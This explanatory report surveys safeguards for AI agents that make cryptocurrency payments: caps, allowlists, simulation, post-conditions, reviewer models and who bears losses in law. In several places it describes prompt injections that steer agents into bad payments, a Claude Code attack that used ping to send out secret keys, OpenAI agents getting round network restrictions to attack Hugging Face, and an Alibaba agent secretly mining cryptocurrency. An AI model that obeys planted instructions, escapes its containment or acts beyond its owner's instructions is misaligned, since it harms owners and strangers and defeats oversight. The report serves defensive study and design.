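OpenAI has since added safeguards to keep models off the live internet during such training, and monitoring that alerts its security staff if a model gets online. These precautions are sensible for training, but an agent that makes payments has to be online. A spending limit on the agent's own wallet would not have prevented this payment, because the ether came from someone else's wallet.

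## Limits and checks outside the model

No training can guarantee that a model will never request a bad payment, so owners also need safeguards that apply after the request and before any money moves. A spending cap, for example, still limits the payment when a planted message has misled the model.

### Small balances and spending caps

The simplest safeguard is to keep little money in the agent's wallet. The wallet can't lose more than it holds, even if a thief steals the key. But the owner has to keep refilling it, and if software does this automatically, a thief can take the refills too. The balance can also grow without the owner adding money, as Lobstar Wilde's did.

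Small balances still tie up money when an owner runs many agents, because each wallet has to hold enough for its busiest day. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smart contract that pools owners' deposits and gives each agent a spending limit instead of its own wallet. In the paper's simulations, this cut idle money by 52% to 77%. But like a bank, the pool invests part of the deposits and may be unable to get them back when agents need to pay.

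A per-payment cap limits the damage from a single mistake, such as an extra zero, but does little against a thief, who can make a hundred small payments within minutes. A daily cap limits the total that can be sent in a day.

Xiang and colleagues prove how much a thief with the agent's key can take before the owner cancels the agent's permission. Let *B* be the money available in the account, *D* the allowance per period, *P* the length of the period, and *T* the time from the theft of the key until the cancellation takes effect. The greatest possible loss is

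min(*B*, *D* × (⌈*T*/*P*⌉ + 1))

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose the account holds $5,000, the caps are $50 per payment and $200 per day, and the owner takes 30 hours to notice the theft and cancel. Those 30 hours can overlap at most three daily periods, so the thief can take at most $600, in at least 12 payments. With only the per-payment cap, the thief could take the whole $5,000 in 100 payments.

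The formula adds an extra day because the allowance resets at a fixed time. A thief who starts at 11 p.m. on Monday can take $200 before midnight, $200 on Tuesday and another $200 early on Wednesday, before the owner cancels at 5 a.m. A $200 cap on any 24-hour period would reduce the maximum to $400.

The maximum loss depends on the response time as much as on the cap, and it rises to $3,000 if the owner is away for two weeks. The formula covers only one agent's permission. If a thief got the keys of ten agents that share the account under the same caps, the whole $5,000 would be at risk.

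Periodic caps are easy to misread because, as You et al. point out, a daily allowance adds up over the life of the permission. A buyer who wants to spend $25 once but approves "$25 a day" for a week has authorized $175. A cap must also count token approvals, and a cap in dollars needs a reliable price for every token in the wallet.

### Allowlists and delays

An *allowlist* is a fixed list of recipients or contracts a wallet may send funds to. It stops payments to mistyped, invented and look-alike addresses, unless they are on the list. It also stops an injected order to pay a thief. But it doesn't check the amount or the reason, so an agent can still pay a listed supplier ten times the amount due or pay the same bill twice.

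The list of approved recipients has to be kept where the agent can't change it. If the agent can add a supplier because an email asks it to, a thief can use such an email to add their own address before requesting a payment.

An allowlist works well for a business that pays the same 20 suppliers every month, but poorly for an agent that looks for new sellers, because the owner must approve each one. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments, makes an allowlist one of eight checks run by code. The others include a per-payment limit, a minimum balance and a review of the first payment to a new recipient. If a payment fails any check, the owner has to approve it on their own device. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly puts exact rules, such as caps and approved recipients, close to the wallet and sends questions of judgement to people.

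A delay before each payment helps only if someone checks the pending payments. In the cap example, if every payment waited 48 hours and the owner always checked within 30 hours, the owner could cancel every bad payment before it left the account. A delay suits large transfers and first payments to new recipients.

Changes that loosen the limits should also take effect only after a delay. Otherwise, a thief who breaks into the control panel can raise the cap and spend the money at once. Lowering a cap or cancelling a permission should take effect immediately, because a delay can hold up a fix, as it did when Moonwell had to wait five days to correct a price.

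### Whether a person can read what is being signed

Sending exceptions to a person helps only if that person can tell a good request from a bad one. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, tested this with people who had used cryptocurrency wallets. Each participant decided whether to sign six simulated requests. One group saw a copy of MetaMask's ordinary screen, and the other also saw a plain-language explanation and a colour-coded risk rating.

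| Request | Risk, as rated by the researchers | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move tokens to another network or swap them | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Approve unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
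| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

With the ordinary screen, about a third of people signed each dangerous request, and around 40% refused each harmless one. In the paper, overall accuracy was 67.9% with the ordinary screen and 84.2% with the explanation.

The explanation clearly helped, but participants mentioned the risk ratings more often than anything else. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people obeying a red warning, which a real wallet might not show for a new kind of attack. The participants also had no real money at stake. The paper reports 64 people in each group, but its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and it doesn't explain the difference.

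People are probably better at checking simple transfers. In an earlier survey by Qin and Duan, 78% of 50 respondents said they looked at the amount and 71% at the recipient's address, while few looked at the network or the expiry date. The amount and the address are the most important fields in an ordinary transfer, but they are not enough for checking a permit such as the one for the coffee subscription. You et al. suggest that wallets describe what a signature allows instead of listing its fields, and they would describe that permit as "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

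Even a clear description is useless if it describes a different transaction from the one being signed. You et al. cite the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, in which the screen showed the signers one transaction while they signed another. Requiring approval protects the owner only if the agent cannot give that approval itself.

An owner can carefully review a $2,000 invoice, but not thousands of 14-cent payments. The 2026 *SoK* describes a "supervised" level of autonomy that is more realistic than reviewing every payment. The agent makes pre-approved types of payment within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions.

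### Simulation and state drift

*Transaction simulation* means running a proposed transaction on a copy of the chain to see its effects before signing. If an agent tries to pay a $250 invoice with a fraction of a cent, or to swap tokens in a fake pool that returns almost nothing, the simulation shows the tiny amount. A person or program still has to compare the result with what the owner wanted. A simulation costs no network fee and usually takes well under a second.

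Simulating a payment doesn't show what someone else could do later with the same signature. A study by You et al. generated 2,130 requests for signatures and had software try to abuse each one on a local test chain. In 1,680 cases, the software made a transfer that the buyer had not allowed. A check that simulated the expected payment let through 840 of these harmful requests, and 630 when it also looked for leftover approvals. The researchers chose the types of error themselves, so the figures don't show how often such requests occur in practice.

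A simulation can also be accurate when it runs but wrong by the time the transaction executes if the blockchain changes in between, which is called *state drift*. Another trader may push up the price of the token the agent is buying. A contract's owner may replace its code, or a token's creator may raise the fee on each transfer. A thief can make any of these changes on purpose after the simulation has found no problem.

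*TxT* (2023), a paper about testing smart contracts, already described a test transaction as "expired" once the real one would no longer give the same result. *WalletProbe* (2025) examined ten browser wallet extensions that simulate transactions and found that an attacker could mislead all of them by getting another transaction to run first. It is still unclear how often this drift between simulated and actual results harms real users.

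### How post-conditions answer drift

A *post-condition* is a requirement that the network checks when a transaction executes. If the requirement isn't met, the whole transaction fails and the owner loses only the fee. The check and the payment are part of one transaction, so nothing can change between them.

A slippage limit, the minimum amount a swap must return, is a simple post-condition, but it covers only one token in one swap, and the agent usually sets it. If the agent follows a planted instruction to set that minimum to zero, the limit offers no protection.

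Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, a preprint from September, describes a guard that writes its own post-conditions. The guard controls the signing key, and the agent can only propose transactions. For each proposal, the guard does the following:

1. It simulates the transaction and records the changes in the wallet's balances, approvals and ownership of contracts.
2. It refuses if the transaction breaks a fixed rule. For example, money may go to ordinary accounts only if they are on an allowlist, and no untrusted contract may keep an approval.
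3. It checks that the transaction doesn't lose too much value.
4. It turns the simulated result into post-conditions and checks that any outcome that meets them also meets the loss limit.
5. It signs the transaction together with the post-conditions, which the wallet's smart contract enforces.

The loss limit in the tests was

*L* ≤ 0.03 × *V* + $25

where *L* is the value the wallet loses, not counting approved payments, and *V* is the value it sends out, again not counting approved payments. Total losses in one session also had to stay within $5,000. The limit has to hold for every price within 0.5% of a reference price. A *solver*, a program that searches for values that would break a rule, either finds such a case or proves that there is none. Ghosh admits that checking the most extreme prices would be enough for this particular rule, but expects the solver to be useful for more complicated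 ones.

Suppose an agent swaps 10,000 USDC for WETH at $2,500 per WETH, and the simulation returns 3.98 WETH. The guard allows up to 1% less than the simulated amount, so the wallet must receive at least 3.94 WETH and spend no more than 10,000 USDC. If another trader moves the price so that the swap would return only 3.5 WETH, the transaction fails, even if the agent set the swap's own minimum output to zero.

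### Results for Proof-Gated Signing

Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 honest. The harmful ones came from 14 types of attack, each with ten random variations. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, more than a dollar went to an attacker or was destroyed, or if an attacker took over a contract the wallet owned.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios stopped | Honest scenarios completed | Attackers' total gain |
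|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation with the same rules, but no post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without checks on what payees receive | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

One person designed both the guard and the attacks, and everything ran on a simulated chain with simplified markets. The 93.6% therefore doesn't estimate how well the guard would perform against real thieves, who would look for attacks its designer hadn't thought of. Ghosh says much the same. Measuring harm by the attackers' balances rather than the guard's rules makes the test fairer, but it doesn't make the attacks more representative. A repeat run gave identical results, which shows only that the software behaves consistently.

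Proof-Gated Signing includes a list of approved payees, so it isn't an alternative to an allowlist. The choice of attacks in the comparison favored the plain allowlist, because most of them used unknown contracts. But the plain allowlist also refused 20 of the 120 honest scenarios, including every trade in an honest pool that wasn't on the list.

The results for state drift are more informative than the totals. Fifty of the harmful scenarios involved drift, and simulation without post-conditions missed all of them. The allowlist missed 40 because those attacks used contracts on the list. With Proof-Gated Signing, the transaction failed in 40 of the 50 scenarios. In the other ten, it went through without loss because the attacker found no profitable move within the post-conditions.

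Those ten attackers could read the post-conditions before the transaction executed, but the 1% tolerance kept their possible gains below the pool's trading fees. In a larger market or with a looser tolerance, such an attacker could profit by up to roughly the tolerance on each trade.

The checks on payees matter because a payment can go wrong even when the right amount leaves the payer's wallet. In one type of attack, a token's creator set its transfer fee to zero during the simulation, then raised it to between 30% and 90% before the payment, so most of the payment could go to the creator. An audit found that Ghosh's first version was vulnerable to this attack, and checking the amount the payee received fixed it.

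### The slow drain and the refused trades

The nine harmful scenarios that Proof-Gated Signing didn't stop were all slow drains, in which the agent made 20 to 30 swaps in an attacker's pool and lost about 1.8% each time. That is within the 3% limit, and the guard can't block such swaps without also blocking honest trades that cost the same. Only the $5,000 session budget limited the loss. Attackers took between $4,530 and $4,760 per session, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without the guard. An attacker could repeat the drain in a new session, so the owner also needs a cap on losses across sessions.

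The guard also refused three legitimate trades because it has to allow for price uncertainty. These swaps, of about $100,000 to $117,000, actually cost 2.2% to 2.6%, less than the 3% limit. For example, if a $100,000 swap costs 2.2%, but the token sold is worth half a percent more than the reference price and the token bought half a percent less, the loss is about $3,190. The limit at those prices is about $3,040, so the guard refuses the swap.

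Honest use can also exhaust the session budget, because ordinary trading fees count as losses. In five test sessions of 40 honest transactions each, 183 of the 200 went through. The budget blocked nine, the loss limit blocked four large swaps, and the other four would have failed anyway. When market prices in the test drifted from the guard's reference prices, only 155 of 200 went through.

The guard's other drawbacks are modest. It usually took about 0.16 seconds and added 46% to the computing work of a typical transaction. Ghosh estimates the extra fee on Ethereum at between 10 cents and $3, depending on how busy the network is. That is trivial for a $10,000 swap but too high for a 14-cent payment, although cheaper networks would reduce it.

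### A second model as reviewer

Some developers have a second model review each transaction. Ghosh tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on 120 of the scenarios, 60 of them harmful. The reviewer was given the user's request and a readable version of the transaction. It stopped 58.3% of the harmful scenarios, while Proof-Gated Signing stopped 93.3% of them.

The reviewer was good at spotting risks early. It refused all five large swaps with a slippage limit of zero before other traders could exploit them. But it approved two of five payments to look-alike addresses, an error that an exact comparison with an allowlist always catches. It also approved every deposit into a fake *bridge*, a service that claims to move funds to another network, because they looked just like genuine deposits.

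Showing the reviewer the simulation results left its overall score at 58.3%, but it made different mistakes:

| Attack, five scenarios each | Stopped without simulation results | Stopped with simulation results |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pool | 1 | 5 |
| Swap with no slippage limit | 5 | 4 |
| Pool whose owner replaces its code | 3 | 0 |

The simulation exposed the fake pool, which paid out almost nothing. The pool with replaceable code paid a fair price during the simulation because its owner installed the malicious code only afterwards. That result was accurate for the blockchain before the attack, but the reviewer treated it as evidence that the trade was safe, which presumably outweighed the reasons to suspect the pool. Five scenarios are too few to measure the size of the effect, though the explanation makes sense and would apply to a human reviewer too.

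The simulation results also raised the share of honest transactions the reviewer approved from 85% to 98%. Giving a reviewer this information is still worthwhile if post-conditions protect the transaction afterwards. However, a reviewer should not read the same untrusted text as the agent, because a planted instruction could mislead both.

### Twenty episodes with live models

The scripted scenarios assume that the agent has already been fooled. Ghosh also let two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku, operate the wallet themselves. Each did ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. The models resisted the instructions in eight of those 12 episodes, ignoring a false invoice and a fake pool, for example.

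In two more episodes, Haiku reported trying to follow the instructions, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked it before anything reached the guard. In the last two, both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, which the guard and a plain allowlist both blocked. Proof-Gated Signing therefore faced only two attacks in the live test and showed no advantage over the much simpler allowlist. The models also knew they were using a test chain, which may have affected how careful they were.

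The guard blocked the transaction because money left the wallet and nothing came back. It had not detected that the bridge was fake, and it would block a genuine bridge for the same reason. An owner who wants to use a genuine bridge has to list it as an exception, and then relies on that list.

### Keeping outside text away from the recipient and amount

Proof-Gated Signing checks transactions that the wallet sends, but not signatures that someone else submits later, such as permits or the payment authorizations used in x402. This is a large gap, since agents make many of their small payments through x402.

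Closure, a checker by You and colleagues, addresses this problem. The buyer first approves the payee, the token, the maximum total and the dates on a screen that the agent and the merchant don't control. The wallet looks up the payee's address in its own records and converts the amount to base units. When the agent later asks for a signature, Closure works out every transfer the signature could allow and refuses if any would break the buyer's terms.

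The merchant's text can still lead the agent to request a different payment, but it can't change the terms the wallet compares the request with. You et al. tested the check that x402's facilitators use, which compares a signature with a list of payment requirements. The check let through 120 of 780 harmful requests when the requirements came from the buyer's terms, and 690 when the merchant wrote them.

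Even with both an address allowlist and a check of the displayed fields and expiry date, 265 of the 1,680 harmful requests in the full test passed. Closure refused all 1,680 and accepted all 450 safe requests. As with Ghosh's test, the researchers wrote both the checker and most of the attacks. They also used a separate program that generated its own sequences of actions, and it found no way to abuse a request that Closure had accepted.

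Closure was then added to x402's standard payment software and tested with purchases on a local chain. A payment of 25 USDC to the approved shop went through. Closure blocked a payment of 25 USDC to another payee and one of 26 USDC to the approved shop, although the software's own limit was 40 USDC and the buyer had 75 USDC left.

This design suits purchases where the owner already knows the seller. It is harder to use when the agent has to find the seller, because the recipient then comes from something the agent reads. The agent could choose from a list of approved sellers, or propose a new one for the owner to approve. Other designs apply the same idea inside the agent. One part plans the payment from the owner's request alone, and another reads outside text but can't change the plan. If the owner asks the agent to pay whatever amount is on an invoice, that amount still comes from outside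 text, and only a cap limits it.

Most of these safeguards have gaps that another safeguard must cover. The table compares their effects, assuming the agent can't bypass or change them. It leaves out measures that act earlier or later: checksums, amount fields that convert units, up-to-date balances in the model's context, and escrow.

| Safeguard | Address errors | Unit errors | False beliefs | Injected instructions | Unauthorized orders |
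|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small balance | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Spending caps | Limit the loss | Stop large overpayments | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss |
| Allowlist | Stops payments to unlisted addresses | No effect | No effect | Stops payments to unlisted addresses | Stops payments to unlisted addresses |
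| Delay | Helps if the owner notices in time | Helps if the owner notices in time | Helps if the owner notices in time | Helps if the owner notices in time | Helps if the owner notices in time |
| Simulation | Little effect without an allowlist | Reveals a wrong amount if something compares it with the order | Can correct beliefs about balances | Reveals immediate losses, but not later ones | Little effect |
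| Second model | Unreliable | May notice an odd amount | May notice a contradiction | Catches some | Little effect if the order looks genuine |
| Post-conditions | Little effect without an allowlist | Replace a broken slippage limit | Stop trades if the market has changed since the check | Limit losses on trades | Limit losses on trades |
| Terms fixed by the owner in advance | Stop other addresses | Stop payments above the maximum | Stop repeat payments above the total | Stop payments outside the terms | Stop payments outside the terms |
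| Human approval | Helps if the person checks the whole address | Helps if the amount is readable | Helps if the person knows the facts | Helps if the person understands the request | Stops them if the owner is the one asked |

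## Whether agents should hold funds that cannot be recovered

Even a well-protected wallet will let some bad payments through, and most of them will be permanent. Some people conclude that agents shouldn't hold such funds at all. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents make mistakes, or fall for tricks, at some rate above zero.
2. They pay faster than people can step in.
3. Nobody can undo a wrong transfer.
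4. Therefore, losses will occur that nobody can repair.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* describes an agent system that made a real swap of 200 USDT, received a false report that it had failed, and made the swap again. The third premise has exceptions, such as an honest recipient who sends the money back, but an owner can't rely on them.

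The second premise is too narrow, because slow losses also go unnoticed. Mavrou's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* reports that two agents spent 11 days asking each other for clarification and ran up more than $47,000 in charges for online services. Anyone watching could have stopped them. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people often don't step in before the money is gone.

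### How rare errors add up

If each payment has an independent chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one wrong payment in *n* payments is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes wrong:

| Payments | Chance of at least one error | Time for an agent that pays once a minute | Time for a person who pays twice a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 17 hours | 1.4 years |
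| 10,000 | 63% | 1 week | 14 years |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 weeks | 41 years |

The error rate of one in 10,000 payments is an assumption, because nobody appears to have published a measured rate for agents with funded wallets. A lower rate would only delay the first error. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors would still have a 63% chance of at least one after about 100,000 payments, which takes about ten weeks at one payment a minute.

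### What changes if each loss is capped

Any agent that runs for long enough will lose some funds permanently, but so will people who carry cash. Lost cash is usually gone for good, so people limit how much they carry. To show that agents shouldn't hold irrecoverable funds, the argument must also establish that the losses will be too large to accept.

That premise may not hold if each payment is capped. If no single loss can exceed *c*, the expected total loss from *n* payments, each with probability *p* of going wrong, is at most *n* × *p* × *c*. At the average x402 payment of 14 cents, 10,000 payments move about $1,400. With a $1 cap and an error probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is at most $1, or 0.07% of the spending, which most businesses would accept.

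An agent's errors are often not independent, which raises the risk of a much larger loss. An agent that misreads a price may repeat the mistake in every payment, and a $1 error repeated a thousand times costs $1,000. Only a cap on total spending prevents this. Errors can also hit many owners at once, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. Small losses for each owner could then add up to a very large total.

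Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) warn that spending limits may not stop every unintended payment. If the amount isn't known when the user authorizes a payment, the limit may not be enforceable, and Circle may only notify the user afterwards.

Low caps also don't suit an agent that has to handle large sums. An agent can't manage a company's $5 million reserve with a limit of $50 per payment. The argument against letting agents hold unrecoverable funds still mostly applies here, and the owner needs delays or human approval, which make the agent much slower.

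### Harm to people who never used the agent

A spending cap protects the owner's money but not other people's. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that agents could use cryptocurrency to harm strangers in ways that are unusually hard to detect, stop or reverse. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. A spending cap would do little to prevent this, because the scheme brings money into the wallet.

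They trace the danger to four properties of blockchains. No bank or government controls the payments (*sovereignty*), and nobody can change the record (*immutability*). Addresses don't reveal who owns them (*pseudonymity*), and contracts pay automatically, so the parties don't have to trust each other (*trustless transactions*). From these properties they derive three "vectors" of harm:

| Vector | Meaning | In the example |
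|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Others can't stop the agent's activity or reverse its effects | The contract keeps taking victims' money even after the agent has stopped |
| Anonymity | Nobody can link the activity to a particular agent | Investigators can't find the agent to shut it down |
| Automaticity | Guaranteed payment attracts helpers and suppliers | The agent offers a bounty for a killing, and the contract pays it automatically |

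An owner can normally stop an agent by shutting it down or removing its access to the wallet. Both methods may fail if the agent runs on a decentralized network, holds its own key and pays for its own computing. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Marino and Juels point to a partnership between elizaOS and Oasis, a blockchain company, that lets developers run agents on a decentralized network. Cobo (2026), a wallet provider, explains in its terms that an agent owns its new wallet and can spend from it without restrictions until a person takes control through an app. Cobo intends this state only for testing and strongly advises against keeping real assets in it.

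The argument is still mostly a forecast. The paper opens with three real incidents, but none involves an agent that its operators tried and failed to stop. Lobstar Wilde and AIXBT lost money from their own wallets. In the third incident, researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency. This incident is the most relevant because nobody had told the agent to do it.

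Marino and Juels acknowledge that blockchains are easier to control than their argument suggests. Issuers can freeze some tokens, exchanges can identify customers, and the public ledger helps investigators trace payments. Marino and Juels expect agents to learn to avoid these controls, as human criminals do.

Critics could also object that people already commit these crimes on blockchains. Marino and Juels reply that agents can act on a larger scale and can cause harm by mistake or through badly specified goals. The second point is more persuasive. The threat of prison may deter people from planning a fraud themselves, but not an operator who doesn't know that an agent is planning one.

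The paper calls for research into safeguards, not for a ban. Its suggestions include testing agents for harmful behaviour before giving them wallets, requiring human co-signers, and building kill switches into the contracts that agents create. Many of these measures depend on the person who sets up the agent, so they would do little against a criminal operator.

### The case for letting agents pay this way

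The case for blockchain payments is strongest for tiny amounts. If a card payment costs the merchant a fixed 30 cents, it makes no sense to charge a card 14 cents. A prepaid account solves the problem for a seller the agent uses often, but not for one it finds during a task and may never use again. A wallet can pay a seller without an account there, and the lack of refunds hardly matters for such small sums.

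The companies that sell agent wallets promote them for more than tiny payments. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that Coinbase advertised autonomous trading and earning as well as spending when it announced its wallets in February 2026. Trading involves larger sums and a greater risk of loss, so an argument based on tiny payments doesn't justify it.

Supporters also emphasize programmable limits. Erik Reppel, who heads engineering for Coinbase's developer platform, told Mavrou that developers can set spending and rate limits on its agentic wallets to prevent runaway spending. Cobo calls narrow allowlists the most effective defence against prompt injection and invented information. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and Cobo states in its terms that it doesn't guarantee its checks will stop every unintended action.

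A bank can put a limit on a card, much as a smart contract can limit spending on a blockchain. The advantage of the smart contract is that it doesn't depend on a company to enforce the limit.

Another benefit is that the ledger is public, so anyone can check how much an agent paid, when and to which address, without asking a bank. But it doesn't contain the owner's instructions or the text that led the agent to pay, and most disputes would be about those.

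People lose cryptocurrency through mistakes too, for example by mistyping addresses. Nobody appears to have tested people and agents on the same payments, so we don't know which make mistakes less often. Even if agents have a lower error rate, an agent that makes 100 times as many payments as a person would make more mistakes in total unless its rate were at most a hundredth of the person's.

None of this shows that an agent needs irreversible payments for ordinary shopping. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that existing e-commerce practices handle agents' mistaken purchases fairly well. For example, a purchase beyond the buyer's credit limit fails. According to the paper, the danger is greater when a seller doesn't check identity or finances. A wallet payment shows that the money exists, but not who ordered the payment. For a $900 laptop that the owner might want to return, a card is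 the better choice.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between banning such agents and relying on better models. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security in the system around it. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way. A program can request a file, but the operating system decides whether to open it. In a wallet, the model would propose a payment, and separate code called a *reference monitor* would approve or reject it.

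The paper draws on long-standing principles of computer security. For a wallet, they mean that an agent should have only the permissions its task needs and no way to change the checks on its requests. Every request should pass through those checks, including a request to sign a permit that somebody could use later. Secrets should not reach untrusted places. Designers should expect that people will approve requests they don't understand.

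One of the 11 attacks the paper analyzes shows how a permitted action can defeat a careful design. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it could run "ping", which tests a network connection, without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and use ping to send them to an attacker. An allowlist of contracts has the same weakness if a listed contract can forward money anywhere.

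The hardest part of the proposal is writing the rules, because an agent's task changes as it works and there is no exact test for instructions such as "do not share sensitive data". Christodorescu and colleagues don't want another language model to make the final decision, because it would be unpredictable too. Payments are easier than most cases because code can enforce a rule such as "pay at most $50 to these 20 addresses", but someone still has to turn an instruction like "pay our usual suppliers" into a list.

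The paper covers attacks and explicitly excludes hallucinations, so its claims don't extend to mistakes an agent makes without an attacker's involvement. The same checks can still catch some of those mistakes, such as a payment to an invented address.

A more serious objection is that a capable model might break out of any system built to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software, then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Christodorescu and colleagues answer that the design was faulty because the service could make unauthorized outside requests, so not everything passed through the checks. That diagnosis is fair, but it came after the attack, and the principle helps a wallet's owner only if somebody finds such gaps before an agent exploits them.

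Real-money evidence for the middle view is limited. Barton and colleagues conclude from their trading event that reliability depends on the surrounding system as well as the model. Their design let owners withdraw unused ether or pause the agent at any time. But every agent used the same model, so the event can't show how much the choice of model matters. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* found that the measured benefit of a safety layer depended largely on the model underneath it, so the choice of model may still matter even when the surrounding system is good.

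### Who bears the loss under the terms of service

Suppose an agent loses $2,500 and the recipient can't or won't return it. The owner may want compensation from the developer who built the agent or the company that provided the wallet. The wallet companies' terms put nearly all of the loss on the user:

| | Circle, May 2026 | Cobo, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | The user is responsible, even without having given specific instructions | They count as the user's own, even if the user didn't intend them |
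| Injected instructions | The user is responsible for the agent's security | Cobo isn't liable for payments within the permissions the user approved |
| Reversing a payment | Circle can't do it | Cobo can't do it |
| Most the company will pay | $250 | The fees the user paid in the previous 12 months |

A Cobo customer who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $2,500. They would usually recover nothing, because Cobo accepts liability only in narrow cases, such as when gross negligence causes its signing system to fail. It doesn't limit its liability for fraud or wilful misconduct.

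Base's *Terms of Service* similarly make users "fully responsible" for anything signed with their private key, which, read literally, includes payments by a thief who has stolen it. Coinbase's terms for individual US users make the outside company that provides an app solely responsible for that app, but that company's own terms may pass the responsibility on to the user. A company can still choose to pay, as Bankr promised to do after its breach.

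### What the law adds

Companies can't settle everything through their terms. In the United States, the main law on agents' transactions is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act dates from 1999, but its definition of an "electronic agent" is broad enough to cover AI agents. Under Minnesota's version (Minnesota Statutes, *Automated Transactions*), two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. An owner therefore can't get out of a purchase just by showing that nobody reviewed it.

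Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) interprets Section 10 of the act as letting customers reverse a transaction if the agent's provider gave them no means to prevent or correct an error. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets it similarly and adds that companies can't remove this right by contract.

The section's wording is narrower than these summaries suggest. It covers an error an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website. If the buyer's own agent types 100, the individual hasn't made the error. A lawyer could stretch the wording to argue that the AI company's agent is "somebody else's" when its user gives it an order.

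Section 10 would also be little use for most losses that blockchain agents suffer. It cancels a deal between two parties, so it doesn't help someone who has paid a mistyped address or an anonymous thief. Even against a known seller, it gives the buyer only a legal claim to a refund.

A claim against the developer may be more promising. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm caused by agents, considers a case in which a user asked for help arranging meetings or a chance to speak, and the agent made a five-figure financial commitment. The paper argues that such a general request shouldn't count as permission to spend that much. If the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap, limited authority or a confirmation step, the developer, tool provider or company that deployed it might be liable. The paper is proposing how to apply existing law and doesn't report what courts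 have done.

The user would also need evidence that the agent exceeded its instructions. For this, *Acting with AI* relies mainly on a complete log of the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the results. A blockchain records only the payment, so a user who doesn't keep the rest of the log may be unable to prove it.

The owner could sue a human agent directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that human agents owe legally enforceable duties of loyalty and care to the people they represent. Software is not a legal person and cannot legally own money, so the owner has to find a person or company to sue instead.

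The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive strengthens claims against software makers. According to the same survey, it covers AI systems and makes producers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Member states have to put it into national law by December 2026. The directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so tokens sent to the wrong address probably would not qualify. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

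No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when an AI agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong place or follows a thief's instructions. Courts also don't appear to have ruled on whether a $250 limit is valid in such a case, whether Section 10 covers a mistake by the user's own agent, or whether leaving out a spending cap makes a developer negligent. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might refuse to enforce terms that put all responsibility on the user if it found them grossly unfair.

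Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* predicts that the first major legal conflicts in this field will be over losses, as companies try to pass the cost to one another. Public rulings on wallets may take longer because Circle's terms send most disputes to confidential arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and Cobo's also require arbitration. Rodrigo Coelho, who runs the blockchain software company Edge & Node, told Mavrou that for now the team that deploys an agent is responsible for what the agent does.
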